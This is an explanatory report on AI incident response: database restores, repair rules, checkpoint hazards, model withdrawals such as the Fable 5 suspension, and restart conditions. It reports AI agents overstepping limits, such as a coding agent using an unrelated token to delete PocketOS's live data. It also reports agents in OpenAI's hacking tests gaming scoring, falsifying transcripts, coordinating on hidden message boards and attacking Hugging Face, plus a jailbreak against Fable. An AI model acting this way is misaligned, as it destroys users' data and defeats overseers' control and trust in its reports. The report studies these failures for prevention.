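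Two months later, on April 24, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and decided to delete a storage volume. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses. Crane hadn't known that the token also allowed live data to be deleted. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because the hosting company, Railway, stored them in the same volume as the data.

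PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the separate payment system kept billing them.

Railway later recovered the data. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, wrote in a support request that the company said it had used offsite "disaster backups", which it keeps whether or not customers have set up their own. PocketOS could not have counted on this recovery. After someone else lost a volume on April 13, a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

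The case also shows why it helps to delay deletions. Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions made through its API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours. With that delay, PocketOS could have undone the agent's nine-second deletion and ended the outage within minutes of noticing it.

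All three owners got their data back, though two of them depended on a copy they had not known about. People who never recover their data may be less likely to write about it, so these three cases are weak evidence of the usual outcome. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control. Every night an automatic job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it to test whether the backup works. He also runs all Terraform commands himself.

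### Agents that repair their own mistakes

An agent is often the quickest way to repair damage because it is already connected to the affected systems. But Vanlightly describes a case in which Google's Gemini agent tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if it had succeeded. It then moved the user's files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in a place where they had never been. Vanlightly doubts that an agent so mistaken about its surroundings should attempt a repair at all.

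A possible solution is to write the repair instructions in advance. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a system in which each rule has three parts: a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident in plain language, and a remedy for the agent to carry out. For example, one rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code. It checks whether a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected folder. If so, the remedy is to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed there.

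After each use of the named tool, the agent itself runs the check on the current state of its environment and its recent steps. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy and abandons the original task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans before they run.

Xiao and colleagues tried this with three kinds of agent, all running GPT-5: one that writes and runs code, one that acts in a simulated household, and one that uses a web browser. They gave the agents tasks designed to cause incidents and excluded tasks that caused none. The percentages here are shares of all incidents.

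| | Code | Household | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Remedied | 122 of the 122 where a remedy applied | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Recurrence prevented | 535 (94%) | 138 (97%) | 43 (91%) |
| Average time to check | 6.9 seconds | 8.6 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
| Average time to remedy | 10.5 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 25.9 seconds |

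The paper reports that detection, remediation and prevention of recurrence each succeed more than 90% of the time. The totals support this, but the remediation figure leaves out most of the code incidents. In 18 of the 25 categories of code risk, which contain 445 of the 567 code incidents, the researchers treated the incident as irreversible and did not count remedies. That is reasonable for some categories, such as posting a sensitive file online. Others are bugs in code the agent has just written, such as predictable random numbers, which a programmer could normally fix by rewriting a line. For the code agent, the experiment therefore mostly tests whether it notices incidents and prevents repeats.

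The researchers also wrote the rules by hand from the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk, so the rules covered exactly the incidents the tasks would produce. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from the risk categories and a few example tasks, detection was 85% for code, 96% for the household and 89% for the browser. Some of GPT-5's remedies were impossible, such as "restore deleted file". A company writing rules for its own agents would have no list of future incidents, so its rules would probably do worse than either set.

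The written remedies did help. When Xiao and colleagues removed them in a separate comparison and let the agent work out its own repair, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the household and from 98% to 77% in the browser, and repairs took roughly 30% longer. This supports Vanlightly's doubts about agents left to improvise, but also suggests that an agent can often carry out a repair somebody else has planned.

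To test whether the new blocking rules prevented repeats, the researchers ran a sample of tasks three times, keeping the rules from each round. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 in 100 code tasks, from 67 to 5 to 2 in 100 household tasks, and from 8 to 1 to 0 in 50 browser tasks. Because every round used the same tasks, this is good evidence that the rules stop an agent from repeating known mistakes, but weaker evidence that they prevent new ones.

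AIR raised no false alarms on 50 harmless household tasks or 35 harmless browser tasks. But the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks, and a task that fails early gives the rules fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Even the household result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, an agent doing 1,000 harmless tasks a day would wrongly abandon about 60 of them, and might first delete a file its owner wanted while trying to repair harm that hadn't happened. The researchers did not report this test for the code agent.

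The checks increased the average time for harmless tasks from 27.4 to 39.6 seconds in the household and from 64.8 to 90.6 seconds in the browser, an increase of roughly 40–45%. That delay is harder to justify for an agent that sorts photographs than for one that can delete a company's database. Xiao and colleagues suggest running the checks in parallel on a smaller model, or only after commands that look risky.

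### When an accurate restore is unsafe

Restoring a checkpoint returns an agent to an earlier state but does not undo changes in outside systems, such as the bank, the mailbox and the staff list. Suppose an agent pays an approved invoice for $4,000 and crashes before recording the payment. If staff restore a checkpoint from just before the payment, the agent will find the invoice approved and unpaid, and pay it again. The company loses $4,000 even though the checkpoint was accurate.

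Permissions can go out of date in the same way. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a checkpoint contains a list of employees who may receive sensitive documents. After one of them leaves the company, someone restores the checkpoint, and the agent goes on sending documents to the former employee, who no longer has any right to them.

Wu and colleagues reviewed twelve systems that save and restore agents, and tested five. LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's progress through its task, Hermes and Cline save mainly the project files, and E2B saves an entire virtual computer. The researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of the five, 1,735 runs in all, and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run. They used AI agents to look for failures in the records and confirm them by restoring the checkpoint. A manual inspection found these judgements 99.5% accurate.

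| What went wrong after the restore | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint had left out something the agent needed | 1,166 | 67.2% |
| The saved parts came from different moments | 489 | 28.2% |
| Something outside the system had changed since the checkpoint | 198 | 11.4% |
| Repeating a step gave a different result | 1,174 | 67.7% |
| The agent had lost its record of a lasting action outside the system | 40 | 2.3% |

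The researchers counted any difference that could change the outcome of the task, and language models often give different answers when they repeat a step, so the two-thirds figure doesn't mean that all those restores were dangerous. The 2.3% probably understates the risk for an agent that handles money, because few of the benchmark tasks involved any lasting action outside the system. E2B had none of the first two failures because it saves files and memory together, but restoring a computer doesn't restore the bank's records.

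An agent that records each payment after making it may pay twice if it is interrupted between the two steps, and recording the payment first may cause the agent to miss it instead. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 tasks that involved payments, messages or changes to online resources, and interrupted each task at that point. When the agent acted first, recovery failed in 90 tasks, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded first, recovery failed in 93, typically because the agent skipped an action it had not yet taken. These failure rates are a worst case, because interruptions at that exact moment are rare in practice.

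The remedy has to involve the other party, such as a bank. The agent can attach a unique number to each payment, and the bank can refuse to process the same number twice. Before it resumes, the agent can also ask the bank what has already gone through and check that its permissions still hold. Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism for rechecking such outside facts in any of the systems they reviewed. They also recommend saving exact times and versions, because a word like "now" means something else after a restore. That word appeared 222 times among the phrases in saved notes that depended on outside context.

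### Agents that change themselves

Some agents save lessons from their work as memories, new tools or rules for handling a type of task, and use them later. The developer may never have approved these changes, so returning to the developer's last release won't necessarily remove them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 683 papers on such agents and related systems. It emphasises that a saved lesson can start out harmless and become unsafe when the agent applies it more widely.

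Suppose a manager on a busy Friday tells a refund agent to skip the usual approval for one customer. The agent saves a note that this customer's refunds don't need approval. A week later, it condenses several notes into a rule that regular customers' refunds don't need approval, and shares the rule with a second agent. When someone notices the problem, deleting the original note won't fix it, because both agents now follow the broader rule.

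According to the survey, an attacker needs only one route to succeed, while recovery has to deal with every place where the bad influence could become active again. If a bad note has 50 descendants and staff find and delete 90% of them, five remain, and an agent that is still learning can build new rules on those.

Restoring the agent's whole memory to the day before the note removes every descendant stored there, including the ones nobody has found. It also removes everything useful the agent has learned since, and it doesn't affect the second agent. A developer can avoid some of this loss by recording which earlier notes each new note or rule came from, so that staff can trace the descendants forward. Chen, Feng and colleagues found little evidence on how well anyone can repair descendants, or on what happens once an agent starts learning again. Most of the research they reviewed is about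 screening what enters memory and limiting damage locally. They want tests that follow a bad influence over time, because blocking it once doesn't show that the agent won't relearn it.

Strictly limiting which changes an agent gets to keep may be easier than undoing them later. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes testing each change on fresh examples and then trying it in a limited release before making it permanent. So far Lonkar has tested the method only in a statistical simulation. It also would not help with refunds that an agent has already paid. Even if staff find every copy of the refund rule, the company still has to decide whether to ask its regular customers for the money back.

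## Withdrawing a model version from use

Withdrawing a model version means ending or suspending access to it, whether or not the developer offers a replacement. Restoring a database or cancelling an order repairs damage already done, but if the model keeps causing damage and no filter or earlier version is good enough, the developer may have to withdraw it.

### Suspension, retirement and recall

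Several measures involve withdrawing a model, and they differ in what happens next.

| Measure | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Withdraws a version and puts an earlier one in its place | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| Suspension | Stops access for now and intends to restore it | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Planned retirement | Ends access on a date announced beforehand | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, June 2026 |
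| Recall | Retrieves or disables copies that customers already have | A faulty diagnostic program installed in hospitals |

The EU's AI Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly, for a measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall aims to have the system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled. Suppose a company has sold a hiring program to 300 employers, who run it on their own computers. A withdrawal stops more employers from buying it, but only a recall affects the 300 who already have it. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can do both at once by switching it off.

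Article 20 of the Act deals with high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell the distributors and the organisations using it. These duties apply even if no one has been hurt, so they can cover a hazard that the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents would not.

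### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Fable and told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, and he did so that day.

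Accounts of the next 24 hours differ, but in both Anthropic had about a day at most to act. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government, without earlier warning, gave it 90 minutes to fix Fable or withdraw it. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, relaying Politico's reporting, reports that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to take Fable down voluntarily. An official quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, called export controls "a last resort".

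The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, according to the text quoted by News Times (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone by 10 p.m.

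Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern, which the company understood to be a jailbreak. The company objected to treating a narrow flaw as grounds for "recalling a commercial model" used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

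No public evidence shows that the jailbreak harmed anyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic sets Fable's filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the bypass fell within that margin.

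The safeguards failed to block something they were meant to block, but researchers found the failure during a test, so the episode was at most a near miss. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing it down. But the government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* analysed it, and officials' public explanation was mostly about the company's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the concerns.

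Anthropic had already been fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The jailbreak therefore seems to have triggered the order but was probably not its only cause.

Customers could still use Anthropic's other models. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces Amazon's notice telling its cloud customers that they could keep using Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Marketplaces, a site for Claude users, reported that new sessions switched to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, while requests sent to Fable by other companies' software returned errors.

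GitLab, a platform for software developers, offered Fable in its chat tool. GitLab's incident record, *Duo* (2026), states that everyone who selected Fable there got an error. Staff removed Fable from the product, and users had to choose another model by hand. An automatic switch would have spared them the errors, though some customers might not want to be moved to a different model without their knowledge.

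Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter cited "significant progress" in talks and a finding that appropriate safeguards were in place. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day after an absence of almost three weeks. Fable had been available for three days before the withdrawal.

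Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. But it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to the commerce secretary's letter (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

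Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so the order applied equally to a foreign user asking for a recipe and one asking for an exploit. Anthropic's account describes a new filter but no retraining of the model. If the jailbreak was the whole problem, it might have been enough to send all of Fable's cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 for two weeks and leave the rest of the service running.

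### When people depend on a model

Withdrawing a model costs more once customers depend on it. Under the earlier rule, a restriction is justified when the chance of a real problem exceeds the restriction's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose withdrawing a model would prevent $10 million of harm if a suspected flaw is real. In the model's first week, customers still have their old arrangements and a withdrawal would cost them $100,000, so the chance that the flaw is real only has to be above 1%. A year later, they have rebuilt their products around the model and a withdrawal would cost them $4 million, so the chance has to be above 40%.

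This threshold rises when each user would lose more from a withdrawal. More users alone don't raise it, because a larger audience also increases the harm that a withdrawal prevents. Fable had a huge audience, but it had been out for only three days, and most users could go back to what they had used before its release. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access (Fortune, 2026). Few of them can have built much around the model by then, but the same order a year later would have done far more damage.

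Tay and Galactica were even easier to withdraw because no one had a product that depended on them. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours because users had got it to post racist messages on Twitter. Galactica, which was meant to help scientists find and summarise research, was available as a public demonstration for three days. Meta removed it after scientists showed that it produced fluent nonsense and invented references, though some researchers regretted losing it.

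OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been available there for more than a year, and its removal was a product decision, not a response to a safety failure. Users immediately protested. Many preferred GPT-4o's warmer conversation, some had come to regard it as a friend, and others had built creative work or daily routines around how it behaved. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, and Sam Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake.

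On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though ChatGPT had so many users that this was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. It had given them two weeks' notice and had spent the intervening months adding ways to adjust the tone of its newer models.

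OpenAI had partly rolled back this same model's flattery in April 2025. A warm manner can attract people to a model and make its bad advice more persuasive, so the users most attached to it may include some of those it puts at risk. A developer therefore can't treat protests as evidence that a model is safe. It can't dismiss them either, because someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may be badly upset to find it gone, and an emergency withdrawal leaves no time to prepare them.

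The main remedy for planned retirements is advance notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Claude Marketplaces noted that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 retired on June 15, three days after the government's order. Requests to them would also return errors, but customers had been told to expect them.

### Reasons to keep a flawed model running

A developer that withdraws a model bears most of the cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a model earns $2 million a day and has a flaw that does $500,000 of harm a day to the public, a tenth of which the company expects to pay in compensation. Withdrawing the model for ten days loses the company $20 million in revenue and saves it $500,000 in compensation. The public avoids $5 million of harm. If switching to other models costs customers $1 million, people outside the company are still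 better off overall.

Much of the lost $20 million would go to competitors. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that pulls a model as a precaution may fall behind rivals that care less about safety. In June, Anthropic was preparing to go public after investors had valued it at $965 billion, and its rivals were still serving their best models. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) saw an opening for cheaper models, particularly those from China.

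Competition can also reduce the public benefit of a withdrawal. If 60% of a withdrawn model's users move to another with the same flaw, the withdrawal prevents only 40% of the harm. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed available, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. The argument is sound if the capabilities are equal, but every developer can use it to justify waiting for the others to act.

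Customers may claim compensation if a company withdraws a model they rely on, and people harmed by a flaw may sue if the company knew about it and kept the model running. Executives may also fear that a withdrawal will look like an admission of fault, although the rules of evidence in US federal courts generally bar plaintiffs from using a safety measure taken after the harm to prove negligence or a defect.

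Contracts can remove some of these obstacles. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers' agreements with customers allow them to restrict a model, including by shutting it down. A useful clause would specify who can order a withdrawal, how customers will be told, which model will take over and whether customers still have to pay. It would protect the developer from claims, but it wouldn't replace the lost revenue or stop customers from leaving.

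A rule shared by all developers would deal with competition more directly. O'Brien and colleagues want companies, standards bodies and policymakers to agree on a common approach. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
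- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find it

By Anthropic's description, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. A universal jailbreak posted on a public forum could score high on all four. Anthropic promises to start deploying initial countermeasures for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity. The proposal doesn't set a score at which a company must withdraw a model, so a developer can agree that a jailbreak is severe and still decide that filters are enough.

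### Legal powers to withdraw a model

A government can order a withdrawal that a company has no commercial reason to make. The European Commission has had this power over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2, 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

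The Commission can first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Providers normally have at least ten working days to be heard before a decision against them, except in urgent cases. That is a long time if a model is helping criminals, so how useful the power is in an emergency depends on how readily the Commission uses the exception.

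In June, the United States had no law written for this purpose. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to the commerce secretary, identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal basis for the order and calls the order a significant new application of the act. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The order used powers that were not designed for a model people use over the internet without downloading it.

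The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order made voluntary reviews of new models compulsory. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the administration's framework was still secret in October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

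Secrecy also weakens a withdrawal as a safety measure. Other developers can't check their own models for a flaw that nobody has described, and customers can't tell whether they need to review answers they already received.

Medical regulators have had recall powers for much longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to recall a dangerous device, though companies usually start recalls themselves. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been recalled a total of 182 times. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error.

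About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This suggests that many flaws show up quickly in real use, when a withdrawal is still relatively easy, but more than half of the recalls came later. The 6% recall rate will also rise, because many of the devices were new and had had little time to fail. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean few faults, since hospitals can only report the ones they notice.

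The FDA uses "recall" more broadly than the EU does. It includes repairs made while a device stays in use, such as software updates, so the 182 recalls did not necessarily each remove a device from hospitals. Most general-purpose models also do far more than these devices, some of which may only flag suspected strokes on scans. The FDA can compare a device with the use it authorised, whereas a regulator of chatbots first has to decide which of their many uses matter. The study is therefore better evidence that a recall system can operate routinely than that chatbots would be recalled at a similar rate.

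### Open-weight models

Recall mostly fails for open-weight models, because the developer can't switch off downloaded copies or see what people are doing with them. The developer can still publish a warning, release a patched version, and ask hosting sites to remove the old version and cloud companies to stop offering it. These steps work best early. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output, but other people had already copied the model and posted it again. Meta's withdrawal of Galactica was also incomplete, since it removed the public demonstration but left the weights available to researchers.

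Once people have downloaded a model, warnings and patches are much better at correcting accidents than at stopping deliberate misuse. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a flawed model and 9,000 of them install a patched version. If the flaw is that the model gives bad medical advice, the patch prevents most of the harm, because nobody wants to keep the fault. But if the model gives useful help with building weapons, the few people who want that help have the least reason to install the patch, and they may all be among the 1,000 who haven't installed it.

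Supporters of open models reply that access helps people who protect systems as well as people who attack them. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, commercial models refused to analyse the attack code, so its staff finished the work with an open-weight model. In the June withdrawal, organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost it in one evening, and Axios reported that allied countries' cyber defences suffered. A government could not have taken away an open-weight model running on those organisations' own machines.

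The reply is strongest where defenders can use a discovery as quickly as attackers can, for instance by fixing a software bug that a model has found. It is weaker for biological weapons, where copying a harmful design may take days and making a vaccine may take months. It also does not help a developer who finds a serious flaw after release. A company that hosts its own model can suspend it while staff assess the flaw's severity, but the developer of an open-weight model has to do that work before anyone downloads it.

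## Deciding when a failure is over

After a developer suspends a model or rolls it back, someone has to decide when the incident is over. Companies often announce that they have "resolved" a problem, which can mean that the symptoms have stopped, that staff know the cause, that they have blocked a recurrence, or that the people harmed have received a remedy. The pharmacy whose chatbot gave dangerous advice about painkillers had only stopped the symptoms when it restored the old prompt.

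| End | What would establish it | The pharmacy at 9 a.m. on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| The symptoms have stopped | The chatbot answers the same questions safely | Reached |
| Staff know the cause | They can explain the fault and why nobody caught it | Partly reached: they know which edit did it, but not why nobody tested it |
| Staff have blocked a recurrence | A test or rule would stop the same fault next time | Not reached: any employee can still edit the prompt unchecked |
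| The people harmed have a remedy | The company has told everyone affected and offered help | Not reached: nobody has called the 400 customers |

Suppose the pharmacy now posts a notice: "We have resolved an issue with our chatbot, and it is working normally." This is true, but a customer who took the painkillers on Monday could reasonably conclude that she has nothing to worry about. In a better notice, the pharmacy would say what the wrong advice was, tell people who followed it whom to call, and admit that it is still looking into how the mistake happened.

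The four ends can come in any order. A company can pay refunds before it understands the fault, or fix the fault completely without paying anyone.

### Conditions for a restart

In July 2026, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests too early, after fixing the internal software that its agents had used as a message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the software also happened to erase the messages, so the signs of the problem briefly disappeared. The agents soon found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, because they still had tasks they couldn't solve and still looked for ways around them.

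A sound decision to restart needs a reproduced failure, a tested fix, a regression test (which staff repeat on later versions in case the fault returns), an authority independent of the product team, and closer monitoring afterwards. Aviation has applied similar conditions for decades. The best-known recent case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led their software to push the nose down.

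After the first crash, in October 2018, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to handle the fault and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA estimated internally that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA grounded the plane three days later and kept it grounded for 20 months.

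| Condition | For an AI system | For the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced failure | Staff can make the old version fail again | Pilots recreated the failure in simulators, where they also found another flaw |
| Tested fix | The new version passes where the old one failed | FAA pilots flew the plane with new software that compared two sensors |
| Regression test | The same test runs before every later release | Airlines had to test the sensors and fly each plane without passengers |
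| Independent authority | Someone outside the product team can refuse | The FAA, not Boeing, lifted the grounding |
| Closer watch | Staff monitor more of the system's output for a time | The FAA used satellite data to monitor flights |

The first two conditions are harder to meet for a model, because its answers to the same question vary. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 2,000 conversations. If staff apply a fix that does nothing and then run 1,000 test conversations, they have a 61% chance of seeing no failures. They need about 6,000 clean conversations to bring that down to 5%. Even that number assumes the fault stays the same. An agent that is trying to get around a restriction may find a different route, as OpenAI's did, so the test has to measure whether the agent still tries to get around it.

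OpenAI later built a test of this kind, which measures how often a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure during the hacking tasks. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The company also wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In late August, OpenAI was still delaying its largest planned training run of the type that had encouraged the behaviour until smaller runs gave more evidence of alignment. It didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

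Few AI products need an outsider's permission to return to service, but ChatGPT did in Italy in 2023. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) describes the case. After a data breach, Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI disabled ChatGPT there. The service returned that spring after OpenAI had remedied several of the violations, while the authority continued its investigation. Restarting a system before every question is answered can be reasonable if someone keeps track of the open questions.

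### The METR and Redwood investigation

A company investigating its own failure has reasons to prefer some explanations over others. OpenAI therefore let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine part of the Hugging Face incident. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The work was planned for two days at OpenAI but took six, over three visits, because OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, with more data, after they raised questions about gaps in the data they had.

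OpenAI set the scope as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the team read were from July 7 or later. The company chose June 26 because agents first gained administrator access to its software that day, and July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates excluded the first message boards in May and most of the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

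The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They had cheated to get the answers and wrongly believed the scoring program would check their methods. OpenAI separately found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

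That lesson can help developers prevent a recurrence, because they can remove broken tasks and reward agents for stopping when they encounter one. OpenAI has begun training its models to stop in these cases.

The investigation also showed that an agent's records can be unreliable evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7%, contained passages agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the team found were small, obvious experiments, but the team could have missed subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

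Reading 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take one person about 30 years of full-time work, and many of the transcripts were longer. The researchers had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the attackers also ran on. These agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, they failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that the reading agents had lied.

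The team also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could read what the model had done, but couldn't test what it would have done with different instructions.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty and cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that trying not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its judgement calls in drafting the report, but it stands by its conclusions.

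Critics thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and some objected to calling the report independent when OpenAI controlled access and redactions. They wanted something closer to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The board can compel companies to hand over evidence and writes its own conclusions, while METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

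The criticism of the scope is more persuasive. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate, all of which anyone deciding on a restart would need to know. OpenAI did, however, share over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and the published findings are unflattering to it.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" that should never have occurred, and says it worked with CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its understanding. It found that one training run had increasingly rewarded complex cheating, which may have contributed to the behaviour. It believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of training agents to work together on other tasks. These explanations are plausible, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

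METR had already proposed a fuller investigation in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would reliably remove its causes. METR had documented 44 incidents across four developers by May.

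For a full investigation, investigators would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also repeat parts of the training without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects this to take weeks or months, and suggests first establishing the basic facts in a narrower investigation. The six days at OpenAI fit the narrower version. After its own incidents, Anthropic published a transcript of Claude Mythos 5's actions so that others could build on its analysis.

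### Anthropic's changes in October

Anthropic has had to widen its corrections more than once. On July 23, its staff found that Claude might have reached the internet during hacking tests, and the company stopped all such tests that day. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents Anthropic eventually found came from tests built by one outside partner. In August, Anthropic introduced a filter to stop models that try to escape a test or unexpectedly get internet access.

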